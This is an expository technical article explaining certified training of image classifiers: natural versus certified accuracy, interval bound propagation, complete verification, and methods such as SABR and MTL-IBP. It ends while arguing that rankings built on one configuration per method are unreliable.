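# Comparing certified training methods by their Pareto fronts of natural and certified accuracy

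## Natural accuracy, certified accuracy and how each is measured

Certified training methods train neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program called a verifier can later prove, input by input, that small changes to the input will not change the network's answer. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on ordinary images than networks trained without this aim, so researchers judge a method by two numbers. Natural accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier has proved the classification correct under every allowed change.

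Each method has settings that raise natural accuracy at the expense of certified accuracy, or the reverse, which makes it hard to say which method is best. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the field has ranked methods on too little evidence. Judging that argument requires knowing what the two accuracies measure.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

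The subject goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network classified correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it fail. They found such changes, which were hard to see, for every network and image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that could label a picture of a panda correctly but mislabel a second picture that a person could not tell from the first.

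Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes chosen to fool it. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Much fainter changes, optimised against that network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) therefore defines such changes as small but "intentionally worst-case", and adds that the network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

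A proof of robustness must specify which changes to the input it covers. Almost all work on certified training uses the ℓ∞ ball. For an input x and a perturbation radius ε, the ball B(x, ε) contains every input x′ whose values each differ from the corresponding values in x by at most ε. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets all values change at once, each independently by up to two steps in either direction.

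A classifier f computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Let y be the correct class. The logit margin against a wrong class i is

f(x′)[y] − f(x′)[i],

which is positive as long as the correct class is ahead. The network is locally robust at x if the smallest margin, over all wrong classes and all x′ in the ball, is positive. So the whole matter comes down to the sign of one minimum. Finding that minimum by trying every case is hopeless: a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and even if each could take only the five whole steps from −2 to +2, the ball would hold up to 5^3072 images, a number with more than 2,000 digits.

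### Bounding the worst case from below and from above

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave robust training its standard form. Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the network does worse on an example. Robust training asks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

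minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f(x′), y) ].

Training chooses the network's weights to minimize the inner maximum, which is the highest loss an attacker can cause by perturbing the input. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly at every training step for networks of useful size, so every method replaces it with an approximation that takes less compute.

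One replacement is an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point of the ball, computes the direction in which each input value would have to move to increase the loss, takes a step of size η that way, and pulls the result back into the ball if it has left it:

x′ ← Π( x′ + η · sign(∇L) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and Π is the pulling back. After some repetitions it returns an image with a high loss. That image really lies in the ball, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. An attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case.

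It is hard to know how far the loss PGD finds falls below the maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated, higher peaks might exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, but an exhaustive search of the same ball, with ε = 0.1, found an image that the network labelled "two".

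A verifier works from the other side. It computes, for each wrong class, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere in the ball. The usual loss, cross-entropy, rises as margins shrink, so putting these pessimistic margins into it yields a loss at least as large as any that a real x′ could cause. Altogether,

loss at the attack's x′ ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the verifier's bounds.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand quantity, which may leave the middle one high. Certified training in its original form lowers the right-hand quantity, which also brings down the middle one because the middle one can't exceed it. The most successful recent losses combine the left-hand and right-hand quantities.

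### Interval bound propagation, step by step

The bounds must take little compute, because training recalculates them for every image in every pass over the data. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes about the least compute of any method. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer.

At the input, each value v lies between v − ε and v + ε, so the ball is a box with centre x and radius ε in every direction. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine: they multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a vector b. An affine layer turns a box with centre μ and radius r into one with

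centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs drop out because the extreme output occurs when each input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output furthest. Between affine layers stands the ReLU, the function max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. It never decreases, so one can simply apply it to both ends, and the interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Repeating these rules up to the last layer gives a lower bound on every margin. If all of them are positive, the network is robust at x, and that is a proof. Gowal and colleagues tighten the result a little by folding the subtraction of one logit from another into the last layer, and put the cost of the whole computation at about two ordinary passes through the network.

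A very small network shows where this goes wrong. Its only input x lies in [−1, 1], and its two hidden neurons both compute ReLU(x + 1). The margin is the first neuron minus half the second, plus 0.5. Since x + 1 is never negative here, both neurons equal x + 1, and the margin is (x + 1)/2 + 0.5. It runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so it is always positive and the network is robust.

Under the IBP rules, each neuron has centre 1 and radius 1 before the ReLU, giving the interval [0, 2], which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The last layer has weights 1 and −0.5 and bias 0.5, so the margin's centre is 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and its radius is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. IBP therefore returns [−0.5, 2.5], which does not prove that the margin is positive because the lower end is negative. The margin could equal −0.5 only if the first neuron were at 0 while the second was at 2. This cannot happen because the two always move together,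 but the intervals do not record that dependence.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes this defect in general form. For a network of purely linear layers, the exact radius comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking absolute values, so opposing effects can cancel. IBP takes absolute values in every layer before multiplying, which prevents this cancellation. In the toy network, the exact radius is |1 − ½| = 0.5, while IBP's is 1 + ½ = 1.5.

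IBP bounds can also be exact. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), the main earlier benchmark of certified training methods, gives the example 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The interval rules give [0, 2], which is exactly right because no quantity enters the calculation twice. How loose IBP is depends on the network's weights, which training can change. Gowal and colleagues found that training a network on the IBP bound itself made the bound tight enough to be useful, even though it is weak for networks in general.

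### Incomplete and complete verification

IBP is an incomplete verifier. Its proofs are valid, but when it fails to prove robustness, the network may or may not be robust, as the toy example shows.

CROWN, another incomplete verifier, is slower and usually much tighter. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how CROWN works backwards from the output, expressing the margin as a linear function of earlier layers until it reaches the input. If a ReLU's input is positive throughout the ball, CROWN substitutes the exact expression. If the input could have either sign (an "unstable" neuron), CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines, which introduces some slack. In the toy network neither neuron is unstable, so CROWN recovers the margin as x/2 + 1, whose minimum on [−1, 1] is 0.5, and the proof succeeds. A hybrid called CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and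 CROWN's backward pass only for the output.

Given enough time, a complete verifier would settle every case. Most use branch and bound. They first compute a quick bound and, if it is inconclusive, split the problem into parts and bound each part. IBP can solve the toy problem with this method. On x in [0, 1] it gives a lower bound of 0.5, which proves that half. On [−1, 0] it gives exactly 0, but a proof needs a positive bound. Splitting that half in two gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.5, so the bounds are now positive on all of [−1, 1]. If the search had found an input with a negative margin, it would have stopped with a disproof.

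*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found that splitting the input is highly effective for networks with few inputs. Images have thousands of inputs, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) splits unstable neurons instead, which earlier work had shown to be far more efficient in such cases. One branch assumes that the neuron's input is negative, so its output is zero. The other assumes that the input is non-negative, so the ReLU passes it on unchanged. In both branches the neuron no longer adds slack, and once a branch has fixed all of its unstable neurons, the network is linear there.

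The number of branches can double with every split. The verification problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Good bounds discard most branches early, but some images would still take too long to verify, so in practice every complete verifier runs with a timeout. CTBench ran MN-BaB, Ferrari and colleagues' verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues set the same limit for α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN placed first among the thirteen tools ranked in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

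An image counts as not certified if the verifier runs out of time on it. Published certified accuracies are therefore lower bounds, and they depend on the verifier and the timeout as well as on the network. For example, on one CIFAR-10 network in CTBench, IBP alone certified 0.62% of the test images, while MN-BaB certified 64.41%.

The word "proof" also needs a small qualification, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that rounding could decide whether they were valid. This concerns borderline cases and does not seem to affect the comparisons of training methods.

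### Three accuracies and four standard tests

Alongside natural and certified accuracy, papers often report adversarial accuracy: the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a specific attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples and a verifier can miss proofs, so the share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between the two:

certified accuracy ≤ truly robust share ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ natural accuracy.

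The same CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 7,882 of 10,000 unperturbed test images. At ε = 2/255, 6,769 of these withstand the attack, and MN-BaB certifies 6,441. This leaves 328 images with neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness.

The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is much larger for a network trained against PGD alone. In the same setting, Mao and colleagues report a natural accuracy of 88.67% and an adversarial accuracy of 72.41%, both better than the certified network's. They put its certified accuracy at roughly zero, based on only ten images, none of which MN-BaB could certify within 1,000 seconds each. The sample is small, but ten failures out of ten leave little doubt that certified accuracy is lower than adversarial accuracy. The PGD-trained network may well be the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it. Certified training aims to produce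 networks whose robustness can be proved.

Most comparisons use three image collections, each with 10,000 test images:

- MNIST has greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. The usual harder test sets ε = 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white.
- CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with ε = 2/255 or 8/255.
- Tiny ImageNet has colour images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255.

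The network is nearly always CNN7, which has five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Every layer except the last is followed by batch normalisation, a rescaling step that steadies training, and then a ReLU. Gowal and colleagues' "large" model has the same layers without batch normalisation, and they counted about 230,000 hidden neurons and 17 million parameters in its CIFAR-10 version. This is far smaller than current commercial models but still large for a complete verifier. In CTBench's certified network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, between 1.5% and 3.4% of the neurons are unstable, so there are several thousand neurons that the verifier may have to split.

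CTBench's figures show that certified training lowers natural accuracy. The table compares ordinary training of a CNN7 with training by MTL-IBP, one of the strongest certified methods.

| Test | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | Natural accuracy, MTL-IBP | Adversarial accuracy, MTL-IBP | Certified accuracy, MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 99.50% | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
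| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 91.27% | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 91.27% | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 47.96% | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

Training for certified accuracy lowers natural accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the drop is about 12 points at the smaller radius and 37 at the larger, where the certified network misclassifies nearly half of the unaltered images. On Tiny ImageNet natural accuracy falls 12 points from 48%. These losses are for particular settings of MTL-IBP. Mao and colleagues tuned every method for certified accuracy and treated any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. Someone who wanted a different balance would have chosen other settings and got different results.

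## The training methods and the settings that trade accuracy for certifiability

Each training method has its own substitute for the worst-case loss and its own setting for the balance between the two accuracies. The toy network of the previous section makes the differences easy to calculate. Its unperturbed input is x = 0, its perturbation radius is 1, and its margin at any x in the ball is (x + 1)/2 + 0.5. With only two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss:

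loss = ln(1 + e^(−margin)).

At the unperturbed input the margin is 1 and the loss is 0.313. The worst input in the ball is x = −1, where the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. PGD finds this input because the loss rises steadily towards it, so the adversarial loss is also 0.474. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.974. Just over half of that loss comes from slack in the bound, since no input in the ball has a loss above 0.474. Ordinary training lowers the 0.313, adversarial training the 0.474, and pure IBP training the 0.974.

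### Training on bounds for the whole ball

Gowal and colleagues mixed the IBP loss with the natural loss, meaning the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image:

κ · L_natural + (1 − κ) · L_IBP.

In the toy network, κ = 0.5 gives 0.644. Gowal and colleagues started with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowered κ step by step to 0.5 or 0. A higher final κ puts more weight on unperturbed images.

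They also raised ε gradually from zero, and this ramp-up mattered more. At ε = 0 the box is a single point and the IBP loss equals the natural loss, so the network starts on an easy problem. When they left out the ramp-up on MNIST at ε = 0.4, every network failed to train. The best reached 11.35% accuracy, which is what a network would get by labeling every test image a one.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of κ in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a large network trained by IBP with κ = 0 throughout reached 40.59% natural and 28.78% certified accuracy. When κ instead fell from 1 to 0.5 during training, natural accuracy was higher, at 50.99%, and certified accuracy was lower, at 27.32%. Most users would accept losing about 1.5 points of certified accuracy to gain about ten points of natural accuracy, but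 a ranking by certified accuracy alone would place the second network below the first.

The same paper introduced training with the hybrid CROWN-IBP. Its loss has a second parameter, β, which mixes IBP's bounds on the margin with the hybrid's tighter ones:

κ · L_natural + (1 − κ) · L( (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN-IBP ).

Here m is a lower bound on the margins. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the second loss still cannot fall below the worst-case loss. In the toy network, CROWN-IBP finds the exact margin of 0.5, so β = 0.5 gives an averaged bound of 0 and, with κ = 0, a loss of 0.693. Kaulen and colleagues average the two losses instead of the bounds, which would give 0.724.

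Zhang and colleagues started β at 1, so that the tighter bounds would stabilize early training, and lowered it to 0 during ramp-up. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 they kept it at 1 throughout, because they found that linear bounds work well at small radii but limit the network at large ones. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 45.98% natural and 33.06% certified accuracy with one of the two κ schedules above, and 54.53% and 30.45% with the other. Both pairs beat IBP's in natural and certified accuracy.

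CROWN's backward pass has to run once for every class, which is tolerable with ten classes and ruinous with 200. Xu and colleagues removed this cost in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) with a technique called loss fusion. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of a single sum,

S = sum over all classes i of e^(−margin against i),

where the correct class has margin 0 against itself and contributes 1. Loss fusion treats S as the network's only output and bounds it directly, so one backward pass is enough. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, an epoch (one pass over the training data) took 12 seconds in ordinary training and 22 with IBP. With CROWN-style bounds it took 56 seconds without loss fusion and 33 with it. On Tiny ImageNet the version without loss fusion ran out of memory.

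Xu and colleagues also proved that, given the same bounds on the margins, the fused bound on the loss is always at least as tight as the unfused one. But Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because this generally produced better networks. Tighter bounds don't always train better networks, for reasons that apply to every method here.

### Starting from small intervals

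Early IBP training was slow. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 3,200 epochs and spent half of the training steps on ramp-up. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021), Shi and colleagues found that the interval bounds explode in the untrained network and that the ReLU neurons become unbalanced between always on and always off.

The explosion occurs because an affine layer multiplies the radius of a box by the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron. If n random weights with standard deviation s enter a neuron, this sum averages n · s · √(2/π). The ReLU that follows halves the radius on average if the interval centres are spread evenly around zero. A common way to initialise ReLU networks sets s = √(2/n), which keeps ordinary signals at a steady size but widens the box by about 0.56√n per layer. For a convolution that reads 3 × 3 patches of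 64 channels, n is 576 and the factor is about 13.5. Five such layers would widen the box more than 400,000-fold. Setting s = √(2π)/n makes the factor exactly 1. Shi and colleagues' initialisation accordingly draws the initial weights from a much narrower distribution.

Their regulariser, an extra term added to the loss, addresses both problems during ramp-up. One part penalises intervals that widen from layer to layer. The other balances active neurons, whose inputs are positive throughout the ball, against inactive ones, whose inputs are negative throughout and whose outputs are therefore zero. IBP training favours inactive neurons because they reduce an interval to a point, but they carry no information about the image. Kaulen and colleagues multiply the regulariser by a weight λ and by 1 − ε/ε_train, where ε_train is the final training radius, so it falls to zero as ramp-up ends.

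The third change was to put batch normalisation in front of every ReLU, which also evens out the two groups of neurons. Nearly all later methods build on these three changes. Shi and colleagues also dropped the gradual changes in κ and β and trained on the certified loss alone, but Kaulen and colleagues' search later cast doubt on this simplification. Kaulen and colleagues train for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255.

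### Small boxes around an attack

IBP and CROWN-IBP bound the loss over the whole ball. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, proposed bounding it over a small part of the ball, chosen by an attack. They named the method SABR, for "small adversarial bounding regions". Its trade-off parameter τ, the small-box ratio, is the radius of the small box divided by ε. For each training image, SABR

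1. runs PGD in the full ball to find an image with a high loss;
2. centres a box of radius τε on that image, and moves the centre inwards if the box would otherwise stick out of the ball;
3. passes the small box through the network by IBP and trains on the resulting loss.

Moving the centre changes each input value by at most τε, so the box still contains the image that the attack found.

In the toy network with τ = 0.25, the attack returns x = −1 and the centre moves to −0.75, so the box is [−1, −0.5]. Both hidden neurons then lie in [0, 0.5]. The margin is at least 0 − 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.576. This is much closer to the true loss of 0.474 than IBP's 0.974, although the box covers only a quarter of the ball.

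This loss gives no guarantee about the other three quarters, and in general the SABR loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. This does not make the certificates unsound, because a verifier checks the entire ball after training. The loss only has to push the network towards weights for which such a proof exists.

Halving the radius of a box also removes more than half of the average radius that leaves a ReLU layer when most neurons are inactive, as they are in trained networks. A very large box leaves the layer with half its radius. A very small box keeps its full radius if the neuron is active and loses all of it if the neuron is inactive, so the average fraction kept equals the share of active neurons. Müller and colleagues proved that when the box centres lean towards negative values, which makes most neurons inactive, the average output radius grows faster than linearly with the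 input radius. This matters because most affine layers in their networks widened boxes by a factor of 10 to 100.

SABR can weaken the bounds further with ReLU shrinking, which multiplies the interval bounds by a constant below 1 before each activation. The loss then depends more on the attack and less on the slack in the interval bounds.

TAPS and STAPS, which Mao, Müller and colleagues proposed in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (2023), combine intervals and attacks in a different place. TAPS splits the network in two. IBP propagates the ball through the first part to get a box of possible hidden values, and PGD then searches this box for the values that cause the highest loss in the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. The toy network is too shallow to benefit. Its box after the hidden layer is [0,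 2] × [0, 2], and the attack finds the corner (0, 2), where the margin is −0.5, the same as with IBP alone. STAPS starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues write in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) that STAPS gets better results than SABR on some benchmarks but adds complexity, and they aim to show that much simpler combinations do as well.

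### Expressive losses

De Palma and colleagues argued that the best methods share one property, which they named expressivity. A family of losses with a coefficient α between 0 and 1 is expressive if

- every loss in the family lies between the adversarial loss and the certified loss, which in practice is the IBP loss;
- the loss rises continuously with α;
- it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the certified loss at α = 1.

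Because of the last condition, training minimises exactly the same quantity as adversarial training at α = 0 and as IBP training at α = 1. Varying α between 0 and 1 covers the whole range between the two methods. SABR meets the definition with τ in place of α, because its box shrinks to the attack's image at τ = 0 and fills the ball at τ = 1. Gowal and colleagues' mixture does not meet it, because at κ = 1 it becomes ordinary training, whose loss of 0.313 in the toy network is below the adversarial loss.

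The paper adds three expressive losses. CC-IBP averages the margins found by the attack and by IBP, then computes the loss. MTL-IBP computes a loss from each margin, then averages the two losses. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. The table gives their values on the toy network, with m_adv for the margin at the attack's input and L for the logistic loss.

| Method | Loss | Coefficient 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
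|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | IBP loss on a box of radius τε | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| CC-IBP | L((1 − α) · m_adv + α · m_IBP) | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.693 | 0.974 |
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α) · L_adv + α · L_IBP | 0.474 | 0.524 | 0.724 | 0.974 |
| Exp-IBP | L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α | 0.474 | 0.509 | 0.680 | 0.974 |

SABR and CC-IBP agree here only because the toy network's bound worsens in exact proportion to the size of the box, which is not true of deeper networks. The order of the other values holds generally, as De Palma and colleagues proved that, at equal α, neither CC-IBP nor Exp-IBP can give a higher value than MTL-IBP. The same α therefore has different effects in different methods, and Exp-IBP needs a larger α than MTL-IBP to produce a similar network.

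On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, natural accuracy fell steadily as α rose, while the share of images that IBP alone could certify mostly rose. Certified accuracy under branch and bound was less predictable. In some settings it rose and then fell, because a low α leaves the network too hard to verify and a high α leaves fewer correct answers to certify. At 8/255, the best balances were around α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, they were near 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and in a narrow band around 0.1 for Exp-IBP. Even such a small weight on the IBP loss can matter because, when α is small, that loss is often many times larger than the adversarial loss.

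Researchers had added an attack loss to IBP before MTL-IBP. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that Gowal's best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 had needed an extra PGD loss. Without it, the share of images that IBP certified fell from 31.56% to 26.48%. In 2021, Fan and Li used a loss equivalent to MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 as a baseline, and IBP certified 26.22% of images for the resulting network. De Palma and colleagues reached 34.61% with the same loss and the same α. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's more elaborate, multi-stage training procedure and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and regulariser.

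That comparison supports De Palma and colleagues' view that a simple loss is good enough, but it also means that factors unrelated to the loss can change certified accuracy by eight points. Their main evidence for expressivity is that four expressive losses (CC-IBP, MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and a carefully tuned SABR) reached similar accuracies on the larger data sets. This suggests that the exact formula matters little. It is weaker evidence that the accuracy comes from expressivity, since all four runs also shared the same initialisation, regulariser and network.

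### Why loose bounds train well

Müller and colleagues note that IBP, the least precise method, has repeatedly produced the highest certified accuracies, although one would expect bounds closer to the true worst case to give better training. They cite Jovanović and colleagues' explanation that more precise bounds create optimisation problems too hard for training to solve.

A single neuron shows one way this happens. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU between two straight lines. In Zhang and colleagues' description, the lower line has slope 1 if the upper end of the neuron's input interval is further from zero than the lower end, and slope 0 otherwise. Suppose the interval is [−1, 0.99]. The slope is then 0, and so is the lower bound on the neuron's output. If a tiny change in the weights moves the interval to [−1, 1.01], the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. Training follows gradients,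 which describe how the loss responds to very small changes in the weights and don't capture such a jump.

IBP returns 0 in both cases. It uses only continuous operations (multiplication, addition, absolute value and max(0, z)), so its bound never jumps when the weights change slightly. Zhang and colleagues observe that IBP training amounts to training an enlarged ReLU network, a kind of problem that standard optimisers handle well.

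The example also shows that CROWN is not tighter than IBP everywhere. Training with IBP adapts a network to the IBP bound, so CROWN can certify far fewer images than IBP on that network, even though CROWN is usually the stronger verifier. When Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST and verified it at ε = 0.3, IBP certified 89.32% of the test images and CROWN only 34.74%.

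Jumps cannot be the whole explanation, because an earlier method by Wong and colleagues also does badly at large radii, even though it trains on linear bounds whose two lines are parallel and change slope gradually. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with CROWN-IBP on a small MNIST network while ε rose from 0 to 0.3. Under Wong and colleagues' method, the second layer's weights stopped growing and began to shrink when ε passed about 0.2, and the share of images without a proof climbed. Under CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the errors did not climb much. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds constrain the network too strongly at large radii.

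De Palma and colleagues tested whether training with a loss closer to the true worst case produces a better network. They trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR with several coefficients on 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and kept the rest for validation. They approximated the true worst-case loss by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class on 100 of the validation images. The network with the best balance of natural and certified accuracy was often not the one whose training loss came closest to this approximation. At 2/255 the better networks came from losses that overestimated it, and at 8/255 from losses that underestimated it. A hundred images is a small sample, but the result counts against judging a training method by how accurately it estimates the worst case.

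### Why training on them costs accuracy

The IBP loss depends mainly on the margin at the centre of the output box minus the box's radius. This centre margin is close to the margin at the centre of the input box. Müller and colleagues treat the centre margin as an accuracy term and the radius as a robustness term. Training can lower the loss by classifying better or by narrowing the box, and when the intervals are wide, it mostly narrows the box.

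*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues), cited in the previous section for IBP's lost cancellations, examines what narrowing requires of the weights. It defines propagation tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all true outputs, divided by the radius that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. The toy network's tightness is 0.5/1.5, or one third.

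In a network of two linear layers, each input reaches each output by several routes, one through every hidden neuron, and the weights along a route multiply to give its contribution. IBP drops the signs of these contributions, so it misses any cancellation between them. It is therefore exact, with a value of 1, exactly when all the routes from any given input to any given output have the same sign. In the toy network the routes contribute +1 and −0.5, so the bound is loose.

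This condition restricts what the network can compute. If no weight is zero, the sign of input j's effect on output i must equal the sign of the weight from j to the first hidden neuron times the sign of the weight from that neuron to i. For any two outputs, then, either every input moves both in the same direction or every input moves them in opposite directions. If a bright pixel in one corner counted for "cat" and against "dog", a bright pixel in another corner could not count for both. Ordinary classifiers rely on such combinations. Without them, a network has to classify with cruder features, and its natural accuracy falls.

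A network can avoid these conditions through zero weights, because a route that contains one contributes nothing. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of their IBP-trained MNIST network were extremely sparse. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, and therefore recommended larger networks. The study of propagation tightness supports this advice theoretically. It proves that in deep linear networks tightness falls with width and depth before training, and that IBP training raises it again if the network is wide enough. Experiments in the same study showed this pattern in ReLU networks too.

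Gowal and colleagues measured how much IBP training tightens the bounds by comparing IBP with an exact solver on the same networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of the images and the solver 32.04%, so the IBP bounds had little slack. At 2/255 the gap was wider, with 44.12% for IBP and 50.02% for the solver. For CTBench's MTL-IBP network at 2/255, by contrast, IBP alone could certify almost none of the images, and nearly all the proofs needed branch and bound. A loss with a small α tightens the bounds much less and leaves more of the proof to the verifier.

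The trade therefore depends on how good the verifier is. If IBP were the only verifier, networks would have to be trained for tight intervals and lose natural accuracy. A strong complete verifier tolerates looser intervals, so the coefficient can be smaller. At 8/255, branch and bound has more trouble closing the gap left by loose intervals, which fits the larger coefficients that De Palma and colleagues found best there. The study of propagation tightness also found that high tightness is neither necessary nor sufficient for high certified accuracy, so future methods may be able to recover part of the accuracy that IBP-based training gives up.

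### Settings that all the methods share

Several settings besides the trade-off parameters shift a network's balance between natural and certified accuracy, though most papers treat them as technical details.

The training radius can differ from the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with an ε 10% larger than the one they tested, and Zhang and colleagues trained with ε = 0.4 on MNIST for a test at 0.3. In the toy network, raising the training radius from 1 to 1.2 lowers IBP's margin from −0.5 to −0.6 and raises the loss from 0.974 to 1.037. Training on the larger box pushes the network to be robust beyond the test radius, which usually favours certified accuracy over natural accuracy.

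The attack radius can differ from that of the box. Kaulen and colleagues let it be up to three times as large, and they report that increasing it has an effect similar to ReLU shrinking, because the adversarial part of the loss grows and the interval part counts for relatively less. With MTL-IBP, the attacked image may then lie outside the ball, in which case its loss is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss inside the ball. The definition of an expressive loss assumes this lower bound, so the best-performing settings do not always fit the theory. The number and size of the PGD steps also matter. De Palma and colleagues used a single large step in most settings but eight steps on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

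L1 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Many networks outside this field use it to avoid overfitting. In certified training, it directly narrows the intervals in every layer, because IBP multiplies the radius of a box by sums of absolute weights. The penalty also pushes weights towards zero, where they cause no lost cancellations. If the penalty is too heavy, the network cannot fit the images.

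Schedules have less predictable effects. Warm-up epochs train the network on unperturbed images before any bound constrains it, and a longer ramp-up tightens the constraint more slowly. Zhang and colleagues tried ramp-ups of 30 to 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and found that IBP with κ = 0 did not converge reliably on all their networks when the ramp-up was short. In most recent work, ε grows exponentially during the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that, so it stays small for longer while the network is still unstable.

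Seemingly neutral training choices can affect a comparison. Batch normalisation rescales signals by averages over a group of images. Müller and colleagues averaged over unperturbed images only, while De Palma and colleagues used attacked images when computing the IBP bounds. Kaulen and colleagues consider it unclear whether this makes a decisive difference, but their preliminary experiments showed that using more images per training step hurt certified training. Most earlier work on CIFAR-10 used 128 images per step, while they used 512 to make full use of their hardware. Published results for SABR and MTL-IBP thus come from training runs that differ in more than the loss, so a gap of a point or two between them may not be due to the loss.

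## Why one configuration per method gives an unreliable ranking

When Müller and colleagues introduced SABR, they reported that it beat every earlier certified training method on both natural and certified accuracy in all the common tests. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% natural and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 71.52% and 53.97% for CROWN-IBP and 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. Their main table had one SABR network per test. They trained only the SABR networks for this table and took the other figures from earlier papers, choosing each method's best result on any network.

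### How papers claimed the state of the art

Most papers in the field compared their method with others by quoting published figures. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the amount of computing needed to retrain and verify every competing method. But quoted figures depend on the conditions that produced them, which differed from paper to paper.

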